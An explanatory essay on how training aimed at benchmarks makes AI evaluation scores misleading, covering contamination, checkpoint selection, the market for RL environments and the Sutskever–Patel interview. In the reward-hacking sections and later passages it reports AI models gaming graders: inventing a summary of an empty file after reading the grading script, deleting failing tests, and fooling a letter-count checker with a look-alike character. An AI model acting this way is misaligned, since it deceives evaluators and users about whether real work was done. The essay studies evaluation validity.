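# How Training Aimed at Benchmarks Makes AI Evaluations Misleading

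## The claim that developers exploit evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Many benchmarks look like exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on how developers refine language models, Nathan Lambert highlights a question about US GDP per capita in 1850, with four amounts to choose from. Other benchmarks give the model a software project with a known bug and run tests on its fix. Developers publish the scores, usually the share of tasks solved, when they release a model.

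Readers treat a benchmark score as evidence for a capability claim, a statement about what the model can do in general, such as that it has broad knowledge or can do a programmer's work. Hardly anyone cares about the individual questions, such as whether a model can recall the GDP of 1850. The inference from score to capability worked reasonably well for MMLU. Lambert thinks its questions resemble internet trivia more than a test of intelligence, but says the scores tracked models' knowledge well.

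Developers can also look at benchmark scores when they decide what to train on. A score can then rise faster than the ability people think it measures, even if no one copies the test questions or means to deceive. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that something like this was happening across the industry.

### Training and testing a language model

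Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert explains that testers had to put solved examples before a question, typically three to eight or more, so that the base model would continue the pattern and answer it. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It turns the base model into one that responds to a request without examples, and it now includes a lot of reinforcement learning (RL).

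In one pass of reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates, and the model makes eight attempts. The grader, which here is a program but could also be another model or a person, runs each attempt against a set of tests, and two pass. The update then makes the steps in those two attempts more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. The task setting and its grader together make up an RL environment, and developers repeat this process over very many environments.

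An attempt can take thousands of steps, or hundreds of thousands. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the plain form of the method, the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution, and the grade on that solution is then used as the training signal for every step that led to it. The update therefore depends only on what the grader measures, so a clumsy solution that passes the tests counts for as much as an elegant one.

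A model should be tested on tasks it has not practised. Benchmark creators therefore often divide their tasks into a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they should use only for measurement. GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems, have both. If questions or answers from the test split get into the training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and a high score may reflect memorisation.

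Keeping the training and test splits apart guards against memorised answers, but a model that trains on one split still gets practice at the kind of question in the other, because the two share authors, format and difficulty. This practice is not improper. Lambert describes the training splits of MATH and GSM8K as high-quality data, and he considers training on them a rational choice for a laboratory that does not track those benchmarks. A laboratory that does track them will see a higher score after this training and has to work out what the rise means.

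### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. Some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule, including by a finished model. Another common name is specification gaming.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a simple test for such gaming. They gave a model a list of small jobs, each described in its own text file, and told it that a program would check loosely whether it had submitted an answer to every job in the right basic format. One of the files, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the grading script, and then wrote a summary of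 an article that did not exist, in the format that earned the marks. The grader was meant to measure whether the work was done, but it only checked whether every line had something in it.

The same researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often than the first. Part of that increase may come from greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the more complicated tasks to cheat.

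In an older case, a game's score served as both a faulty reward and a faulty benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that points would reflect racing, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark of performance on racing games. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that it was better than humans at racing.

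Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1976 version, about schools, is the closest to the case of AI. He thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators of general achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when teachers aim at the scores.

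Goodhart's law is an adage and doesn't specify how much a measure degrades under pressure. The measure may become worthless, like the boat's points, or it may slightly overstate performance and remain perfectly usable. One has to investigate a given benchmark to find out which has happened.

### The conversation between Sutskever and Patel

Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the current era of AI, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company. In the interview, released on 25 November 2025, Patel remarked that the models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and called this one of the very confusing things about them. He said they did well on hard "evals" (the field's shorthand for evaluations, including benchmarks), yet their economic impact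 seemed dramatically behind. As an example, he described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model agrees effusively and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model agrees again and brings back the first. Sutskever said he wasn't sure how this was possible.

He had two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical was that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so they can't do some basic things, even though it makes them more aware in other ways.

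Sutskever's other explanation was that developers choose training environments with evaluations in mind. In pretraining, he said, nobody had to agonise over which data to use, because they used all of it. In reinforcement learning, developers have to choose from the enormous variety of environments they could build. He had heard that every company has teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix. (A market for ready-made environments has also developed.) He thought these teams "take inspiration from the evals", because they want their model to look good on release day and so ask what training would help on those tasks. If the models also generalise poorly, he said, the two facts together could explain much of the gap between evaluation scores and real-world performance.

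Patel answered, "I like this idea that the real reward hacking is the human researchers". Sutskever did not use the phrase "reward hacking" in that exchange; the word he used was "inadvertently". Later summaries nevertheless attribute Patel's idea to him. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) uses "reward hacking" in its summary of Sutskever's view, and a digest on the website Learning Library credits him with the thought that current practice turns researchers into "reward hackers".

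Patel's and Sutskever's descriptions differ in substance as well as tone. The structure of Patel's comparison holds, with the research team in place of the model, the published score in place of the reward, and general ability as what the score was meant to measure. But "hacking" also suggests a trick, like the invented summary or the boat in the lagoon, and Sutskever's account doesn't need one. The environments can be sound, the graders strict and the model's solutions correct. His account requires only that the tasks people train on resemble the tasks they test on more than either resembles the rest of the world's work.

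To show why that would matter, Sutskever compared two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the proof techniques, and ends up among the best. The other finds the subject interesting, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does really well. Patel said the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every existing competitive programming problem, generate variations, and train on them all.

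The first student's 10,000 hours of practice change what an observer can infer from the result, though nothing in the story suggests that they made the student a worse programmer. A high mark after 100 hours is strong evidence of some broader aptitude, which Sutskever called the "it" factor, whereas the same mark after 10,000 hours is mostly evidence of practice. Patel questioned the comparison's weak point, which is what the second student had been doing beforehand. Pretraining may already give every model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice, in which case no model resembles the second student. Sutskever replied that he did not think pretraining had a human counterpart.

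He hedged most of this. By his own account, he knew about the companies' environment teams only from hearsay. He said he "thinks" the borrowing from evals happens, and that the whole story "could explain a lot". He was less cautious once, after the example of the two students, when he said he thought this was basically what was going on. He also has a stake in the matter, since his company is betting on research into better generalisation and benefits from the diagnosis that the others lack it. This doesn't mean he is wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. He also wasn't arguing that progress had been an illusion. The Decoder reported that three days after the interview he wrote on X that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

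### The argument in steps

Sutskever was talking, not writing a proof. Set out in order, his second explanation comes to this:

1. Reinforcement learning requires developers to choose tasks.
2. Evaluations guide the choice.
3. What a model learns on the chosen tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks.
4. So benchmark scores rise more than the ability that readers take them to show.

He attached a further claim, that this explains why the economic impact of AI lags behind the scores.

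The first premise follows almost directly from how the method works, since somebody has to supply every task and every grader. The contrast with pretraining is less sharp than Sutskever made it, because developers also decide how to mix their pretraining data, and Lambert lists data mixes among the decisions they settle using benchmark numbers. Still, the choice of RL tasks does seem to affect the resulting models. Sutskever said later in the interview that pretrained models from different companies are much alike because they learn from the same data, and that they begin to differ in post-training.

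Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and the conclusion depends on both. Suppose training raises a model's score on a coding benchmark from 50% to 70%, and its success rate on the everyday programming jobs that readers have in mind from 50% to 55%. The model has improved at both, but anyone who uses the benchmark gain to estimate the improvement on everyday jobs will overestimate it by 15 points. If premise 3 were false, success on everyday jobs would also have risen to about 70%, and aiming at the benchmark would have been a good way to make the model a better programmer. If premise 2 were false, the model might still be much better at some things than at others, but there would be no reason to expect the benchmark to be among its strengths.

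Premise 3 is also narrower than Sutskever's best-known line from the interview, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever was comparing models with humans, such as a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. The argument requires a gap between a model's gain on tasks like those in the benchmark and its gain on other tasks. A comparison with people cannot establish that gap, because a model could need far more practice than a teenager and still carry over most of what it learned from one kind of programming to another.

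Patel identified two possible responses to weak carry-over. Developers could widen the range of environments, so that a model trains on building good applications as well as on winning contests. Or they could ask why superhuman skill in contests doesn't produce good judgement about code, and look for a way of training that makes learning spread to other tasks. Widening the range would help if the fault lies in the selection of tasks. It would help much less if the whimsical explanation is right, because heavy reinforcement learning would then narrow a model even if nobody had considered benchmarks when choosing the tasks.

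The further claim about the economy is also empirical, and it needs more evidence than the conclusion does. Economic impact depends on prices, on how quickly firms rearrange their work and on what customers will trust a machine to do. It could therefore lag even if scores were accurate, or be large even if they were inflated. Showing that benchmark-driven training accounts for the lag would require measuring real-world performance separately and comparing it with the scores. Sutskever conceded that researchers do not yet understand what they mean by a disconnect between the two.

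## What counts as benchmark-targeted training

Sutskever's explanation depends on evaluations guiding what developers train on, which can happen in many ways. One team might copy test questions into its training data, while another checks last month's scores before deciding what to build next. Both are benchmark-targeted training, which means any choice of training data, tasks, methods or model version that a developer makes to raise the score on a known benchmark, or that is guided by the score. The definition includes choices guided by the score because a team can try ten training recipes and keep the one that scores best without thinking of this as training for the test.

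### From copied questions to chosen results

The table orders the practices by how directly the benchmark enters training, from most to least direct. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Practice | What passes from the benchmark to the model | Would a search for copied text find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The questions, often with their answers | Usually, if the copies are exact; often not, if someone has reworded or translated them |
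| Training on the benchmark's own training split | Its format, topics, difficulty and style of answer | Only if the search includes the training split as well as the test questions |
| Making new tasks that resemble the benchmark | The developer's understanding of what the test asks and how it is graded | No |
| Choosing data mixtures, methods or checkpoints by their scores | The result of each comparison | No |
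| Choosing which version or result to publish | For a version, one last comparison; for a result, nothing | No |

Searching training data for exact copies of test material is simple. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual method, which is to look for runs of words, or strings of perhaps 50 characters, that occur in both the training data and the test. This requires access to the training data, and when developers keep it private, outsiders mostly have to trust them, as *Gaperon* (2025) points out. Sometimes a model's output reveals the copying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a Baidu model that answered one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions, though none of the four was in its input. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from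 the original.

Reworded questions are harder to catch than exact copies, and they can enter training data unintentionally. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers checked their post-training data against 30 benchmarks for exact copies, paraphrases and other derived samples. They removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks. Lambert mentions another kind of near-copy, a mathematics problem with the same wording but new numbers. This is arguably halfway between a leaked question and a new task, and I doubt any definition could settle which it is.

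A training split reveals less about a test than the test questions do. GSM8K has 7,500 school math problems for training and 1,000 for testing, so a model trained on the first set gets a lot of practice with short word problems that take two to eight calculations and have a single number as the answer.

Developers can target a benchmark with newly made tasks, without including anything from the benchmark in the training data. If a benchmark consists of bugs from a dozen Python projects, a team could collect thousands of bugs from other projects, present them in the same format and grade the fixes with the same kind of test. A search by meaning might detect the resemblance, but the developer may not count it as contamination. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a small model for robots and other devices, says that its contamination statistics exclude "semantically related but independently constructed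 examples". This is a reasonable way to count contamination in the narrow sense, but it also allows a developer to truthfully report almost no contamination after building ten thousand tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark.

When developers select models by benchmark score, information about the benchmark reaches the model without passing through the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which sorts leaks by where the evaluation signal reaches the model, describes this route as repeated queries to the same held-out data. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, as much as the answers to four yes-or-no questions, but developers make such choices repeatedly and the information adds up. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, compares this to overusing a validation set, the data that developers set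 aside for comparing versions of a model. NVIDIA's researchers say that they use benchmarks to monitor training and select checkpoints, and that contamination can therefore hurt the developer too, because an inflated score can lead a team to keep the worse model.

Publishing the highest-scoring version of a model can inflate its score through luck alone. Suppose 16 versions would each solve 70% of all problems like the 164 in HumanEval. The standard deviation of a score is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 164), or about 3.6 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the true value, so the published score would be roughly six points too high. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which would make the effect smaller. Choosing which results to print doesn't train the model, but it belongs in the list because it similarly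 leaves the reader with numbers that someone picked for being favourable.

The table isn't ordered by how much each practice raises a score. One leaked question in a test of a thousand can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. Practice on similar tasks can add far more, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives evidence that it may matter more than contamination.

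### The word "benchmaxxing"

People in the field often call these practices benchmaxxing, but they define the term differently. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines it by method, as optimising toward a benchmark without training on the test examples, for example by synthesising similar examples or guessing what the grader rewards. If test examples do enter the training data, the paper calls that "benchleaking". *AI in 2025*, an essay on the year's progress, also lists hidden contamination separately, but it defines benchmaxxing by outcome, as success on a small set of static examples instead of generalisation. Heiner (2026), an employee of the data company Surge AI, uses the word in the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* to mean training so hard on benchmarks that the result departs from what people care about.

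In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) explained that a benchmark whose answers a program can check is already most of an RL environment, so developers can train on it, or on synthetic data modelled on it, with little extra work. He wrote that lab teams "inevitably" build environments adjacent to the benchmarks, and that models then improve sharply in those areas. Karpathy is a co-founder of OpenAI, but he was describing the industry in general. He also joked that training on the test set had become "a new art form", though *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would not count that practice as benchmark-targeted training.

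If benchmaxxing is defined by its outcome, nobody can say whether a laboratory has done it until somebody has measured how the model does on other tasks. "Benchmark-targeted training" describes only how the developer chose the training and leaves open whether the model became more useful.

### Other reasons a score can rise

A model can also exploit a grader during the test itself. *ImpossibleBench*, a framework for measuring such behaviour, gives the example of a coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, warns that when a benchmark uses old bugs from public projects, a model with open access can find the known fix. Heiner describes a case from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following. One prompt asks for a story that uses the letter "i" at most once, but the checker only counts that exact character, so a response can pass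 by substituting a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

In each of these cases the model gets unearned marks at test time, and it could do so even if its developer had never heard of the benchmark. Evaluators can investigate by reading the transcripts, or by removing the access and running the test again. This problem can still occur alongside benchmark-targeted training. Training on loosely graded tasks may teach a model to look for loopholes, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming in models that had received further training.

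A favourable harness is a separate issue, because it can raise a model's score without changing the model's weights. The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or cost. A developer might give its own model more time or better tools than its rivals get. The resulting score may be real for that combination of model and harness, but it misleads when the developer presents it as a like-for-like comparison of models. Heiner complains that developers are not always open about such conditions.

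Ordinary product improvement also raises benchmark scores. A company that makes its model better at algebra should expect higher scores on an algebra test. One can distinguish such improvement from benchmark-targeted training by asking whether the developer would have made the same choice if the benchmark had not existed. Outsiders can rarely answer that question, and developers may also find it hard.

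### Hard cases

Choosing a pretraining mixture by comparing benchmark scores counts as benchmark-targeted training, even if the data contains no test questions, because the scores still guide what the model is trained on. Developers make these comparisons through ablations, in which they train models on different mixtures and compare the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Gemma and Llama 3, two model families from 2024 whose developers chose their mixtures through extensive comparisons of benchmark scores. The practice would be hard to avoid, since a developer has to compare mixtures somehow and a standard test is better than a guess. It distorts published scores little if the developer selects on a broad set of tests and reports different ones, but if it selects and reports on the same few benchmarks, the scores partly reflect how the mixture was chosen.

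Using a training set that a benchmark's creators published for developers breaks no rule, but it is targeted training by any reading of the definition. Whether it spoils the score depends on the claim the score is supposed to support. *Task Contamination* (2023) holds that a model given few or no examples in the prompt should not have trained on any examples of the task. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly counts a second random split of the same benchmark as "domain-level contamination". Both positions make sense if the claim is that a model can handle an unfamiliar task. But training on the 7,500 GSM8K problems does not undermine a claim that a model can solve school mathematics problems after practising them.

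A harder case comes from computer-use benchmarks, in which a model operates software by clicking and typing. Suppose one includes a replica of an online shop, and a developer buys a different replica of the same shop to train on, with its own errands. A search of the training data for the test questions would find nothing, but the model would still learn where the menus are, which filters exist and how the checkout works. If the developer bought the replica because the benchmark features that shop, the purchase is targeted. The training may still be useful, because customers may want a model to use the real shop. But a good score would support a narrower claim, and testing the model on a shop it has never visited would show whether it had learned to use online shops in general or just this one.

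Coding is the most common case, and the motives are mixed. Users want models that fix bugs, and popular benchmarks test bug-fixing. A company that trains on bug fixes because its customers need them is improving its product. If it then keeps only Python bugs that come with ready-made tests, because the benchmark contains nothing else, it has begun to fit its training to the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers pick training examples to closely resemble those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and that this has effects similar to memorisation.

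Two companies could train on identical data, one to please its customers and the other to improve the benchmark scores in its launch announcement. Only the second would be doing benchmark-targeted training, but the models would be equally good, and readers should discount their scores by the same amount. Readers therefore can't judge how far to trust a score from the developer's purpose. They need to know how closely the training resembled the test, compared with how closely it resembled the work they want the model to do.

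### Is it malpractice?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues introduced the phrase "training on the test task" for training that uses knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark but not its test questions. Examples include adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to pretraining. They say this is "not a malpractice" and work from the premise that it is acceptable or at least unavoidable. They argue that predicting the next piece of text is very different from answering questions and that much legitimate research aims to close that gap, and they ask why training shouldn't draw on knowledge of the tasks a model will face.

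*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a comparison of 30 models, counts a model as contaminated if it was exposed to the "evaluation distribution", meaning the kind of examples that the test draws on, even if the developer did this deliberately. It rates the model T0++ as strongly contaminated on six of its tests. T0++'s developers had said that they trained it on 55 datasets to make it better at new tasks without being shown examples.

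The two papers disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both hold that unequal practice makes scores hard to compare, but they differ over whether to call it contamination, a word that sounds like an accusation of negligence even when the people using it say they don't mean one. HELM explains in a footnote that it takes "a consequentialist perspective" and considers only whether the exposure compromises the evaluation, whatever anyone intended. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training on the test task strongly confounds comparisons between models, and they propose giving every model the same practice before testing it.

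Defining contamination narrowly helps separate memorising from learning. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for a very broad definition, which would include any neighbouring information sufficient to point a model toward the right answer. That definition covers the paraphrases that simple searches miss, but it would also count an algebra textbook as contamination for algebra questions, even though models are supposed to learn from textbooks.

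Other writers do speak of wrongdoing. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, complain that teams may fine-tune on test sets or report results selectively, "often within current norms". They propose a proctored examination for models in which proven leakage would lead to disqualification, as cheating can in a university. Branford and Kraft put more weight on the system than on the culprits. They argue that much of the harm comes from normal practices that each developer can defend individually, although they also regard a few well-known cases as deliberate. Good faith is certainly no protection against contamination: *Measuring what Matters* calls it likely even among well-meaning developers, and Heiner calls it the default outcome. (Heiner's employer sells expert-made training data and runs a benchmark of its own, so it gains when people distrust the existing ones.)

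It seems most defensible to blame a developer for what it claims about a score. Training a model on a kind of task wrongs nobody, and neither does choosing a data mixture by its results. But a developer misleads people if it knowingly trains on the test questions and presents the score as fair, or if it tries many versions and reports the best as though it were the only one. Undisclosed practice is a large grey area between these cases, because the developer may have said nothing false but readers will assume the model had not been prepared for the tasks.

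### Whether people can be reward hackers

Patel's remark that human researchers do the real reward hacking is a comparison, and we can check how well it holds. Reward hacking requires an optimiser that pushes up a proxy, which is a measurement that stands in for some aim. It also requires the proxy to improve without a matching improvement in the aim.

A research team that keeps the changes that raise its scores is, in a sense, optimising for a proxy, the published score. This optimisation is weaker than reinforcement learning because researchers make far fewer choices and also consider costs, user complaints and their own impressions of the model.

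A team is doing its job as long as a model's benchmark score and its usefulness rise together, so a divergence between the two has to be shown case by case. Heiner argues that a team trying to raise a score eventually reaches a point where the score keeps rising but human ratings of the model stay flat, and that the team can continue even as ratings fall, for marketing or internal politics. This describes the pattern well but doesn't establish how often it happens.

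Whether benchmark-targeted training resembles reward hacking also depends on whose aim the score stands for. A company that wants a high score on release day isn't hacking its own objective when it gets one. The boat in CoastRunners collected plenty of points by circling, which counts as reward hacking only because the researchers wanted it to race. With benchmarks, the disappointed party might be a customer who took the score as a sign of general ability, or the company's own management, if it rewarded a team for higher scores in the hope of a better product. In the second case, the comparison with reward hacking fits the team very well.

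The comparison doesn't depend on intent, since the boat had none and people still call what it did hacking. So Sutskever's word "inadvertently" is compatible with Patel's phrase. Intent does matter for blame and for what happens next. A team that has fooled itself will probably want to know, and may change its approach when it sees its model fail on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a team that understood all along has a reason to keep such results private. Unlike the boat's training program, researchers can also notice that the score may no longer reflect what they wanted, and run a test that played no part in their choices.

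## How evaluations come to guide training choices

A series of ordinary decisions can lead a developer to train on whatever its evaluations reward. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to score 75% on a well-known coding benchmark, on which the current version scores 68%. Engineers find that most of the failures involve changes to several files, so the laboratory buys 2,000 tasks of that kind. It also buys 2,000 tasks in which the model has to explain unfamiliar code to a new colleague. The team trains one version on each batch. The multi-file tasks raise the benchmark score to 74%, while the explanation tasks leave it at 68%. Computing time is limited, so the team keeps only the multi-file tasks.

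Nobody in this example saw a test question, and all 4,000 tasks were sound. The batch that the team dropped might still have helped users more, but the benchmark would not have shown it.

Public evidence for the steps in this loop is uneven. Developers promote their models with benchmark scores, and Baack et al. (2026) note that they continue to do so even though researchers increasingly question whether the scores reflect real-world performance. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it advertised the model's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation, and Branford and Kraft report that the company agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Laboratories mostly do not disclose their internal targets.

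Some statistical evidence suggests that developers work on the weaknesses that rankings expose. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines 106 occasions on which a developer's top model changed, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In each of eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, the paper compares the new model's improvement with how far the old model had trailed its best rival. For every additional 10 points the old model had trailed, the new one improved by an extra 4.8 points.

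Part of the pattern could be due to chance, because a model that was unlucky in one category will look weak there and then seem to improve. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and their estimate barely changed. But weak areas may also be easier to improve, and customers may complain about the same weaknesses that the ranking reveals. The researchers say their results do not establish that evaluation causes the pattern.

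The last step, in which developers use scores to decide what to keep, is the best documented, because NVIDIA and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 have described it themselves. It is less clear whether laboratories also use benchmarks to decide which environments to build or buy.

### The market for environments

Two accounts describe this market, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and leading laboratories. Their sources have first-hand knowledge, but they are anonymous and many of them sell environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mix reported figures with inferences that they mark with phrases such as "we believe". (This is Dylan Patel, a different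 person from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.)

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies founded to sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Laboratories also build their own, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. One founder told Barber and Denain that building in-house had become substantially more common. Software companies are another natural source, since they know their own products best.

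A typical product is a working copy of a website such as Airbnb. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains just one.

| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
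| Single task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | People interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two founders interviewed by Barber and Denain |

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even that is small beside the cost of computing. Mechanize, a company that makes software-engineering tasks, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a cheap and faulty task can waste more than it saved. (Mechanize has an obvious interest in that argument.)

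Laboratories use the environments mainly for reinforcement learning. One start-up employee said that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Laboratories also collect a model's successful attempts and train other models to imitate them. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, and laboratories reuse such copies for later models.

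Laboratories often choose training tasks for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing better and worse attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. One said a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Buyers also worry about graders that a model can fool, and they complain about website copies too buggy to be useful.

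Some environments closely resemble benchmarks. Barber and Denain's first example is a software project with a bug and a failing test, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Prime Intellect, which runs an open marketplace, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. But one founder said that coding environments were moving away from the SWE-bench format, towards settings where the model must also use an issue tracker and a code editor as a working programmer would. Another founder expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports, because laboratories look for tasks that are valuable and easy to quantify.

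The resemblance could arise without anyone looking at a benchmark. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a large set of programming tasks, was built automatically from 450,000 proposed code changes to public projects on GitHub. A change was kept only if it came with suitable tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks that also came from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading laboratories to use similar methods, though this is an inference. Anyone who needs thousands of programming tasks with reliable graders will probably end up with something like SWE-bench, because old bugs with tests attached are the easiest source.

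Training tasks that resemble a benchmark are therefore only weak evidence of the developer's motive. Barber and Denain quote nobody who says that a laboratory ordered environments to raise its score on a particular benchmark. The closest remark came from a researcher who thought the best people to design training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Training tasks and test tasks might then be similar because the same people can write both.

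### What laboratory employees say

In April 2026, a group at Berkeley described how it had obtained near-perfect scores on leading benchmarks for AI agents by exploiting the graders, without solving a single task. The Hacker News thread *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (Anon84, 2026) included the accusation that AI companies want advertising copy rather than honest benchmarks. A commenter called tedsanders, who says he works at OpenAI, disagreed. He wrote that OpenAI blocks searches that could reveal answers, closes loopholes in graders and reads outputs to catch unanticipated exploits. If the company cared only about marketing, he argued, it could skip this work and report higher scores. He had the impression that Anthropic and others behave similarly.

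This is an informal statement from one employee, but it is specific and credible about how OpenAI conducts and reports its tests. He didn't discuss how OpenAI chooses its training environments, so his statement and Sutskever's account could both be true. He also conceded that testing many models always introduces some bias, which is hard to adjust for precisely.

Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is evidence that Meta cared enough about its reported scores to choose model versions by them, though it doesn't show what Meta trained the models on.

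The most direct statements that benchmarks shape the choice of training environments still come from Sutskever and Karpathy, who were both describing the industry from outside the companies involved. Their claim is plausible and fits what is known about the market, but it has much less direct support than the claim that developers use benchmark scores to choose data mixtures and checkpoints.

### How selection alone raises a score

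As in the HumanEval example, picking the highest score can inflate the result through luck alone. A larger test reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints of a model, and each would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. The benchmark contains 500 such questions. A checkpoint's score will differ somewhat from 70%, depending on which questions happen to be in the test. The typical size of this difference is the standard error:

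√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

Most of the scores will therefore lie between 66% and 74%. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the team should expect its highest-scoring checkpoint to score about 73.8%. Publishing that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by nearly 4 points, even though every answer was genuine and all 20 checkpoints were equally good.

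The scores of real checkpoints are correlated, because all 20 answer the same questions. If the test happens to suit this family of models, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one checkpoint beat the others. Picking the highest score therefore inflates the result only through luck that differs between checkpoints. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 1.9 points.

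Selection also does some good when the checkpoints really differ. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are again independent. The top score will then be about 5.3 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead will be genuine. Picking the top checkpoint is still the right choice, but its score will tend to overstate its true accuracy. If the team tests it on 500 new questions, the half of the lead due to luck will disappear on average. The new test therefore distinguishes luck from the effect of practising on similar tasks, which would carry over to new questions of the same kind.

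Score inflation grows only slowly as a developer tests more checkpoints. The OpenAI employee gave testing 100 checkpoints as an example of a trick a developer could use. If the errors were independent, this would inflate the score by about 5.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for 20 checkpoints. Inflation can grow much faster when each choice becomes the starting point for the next, as when a team keeps a data mixture because it scored well and then builds new variants of it.

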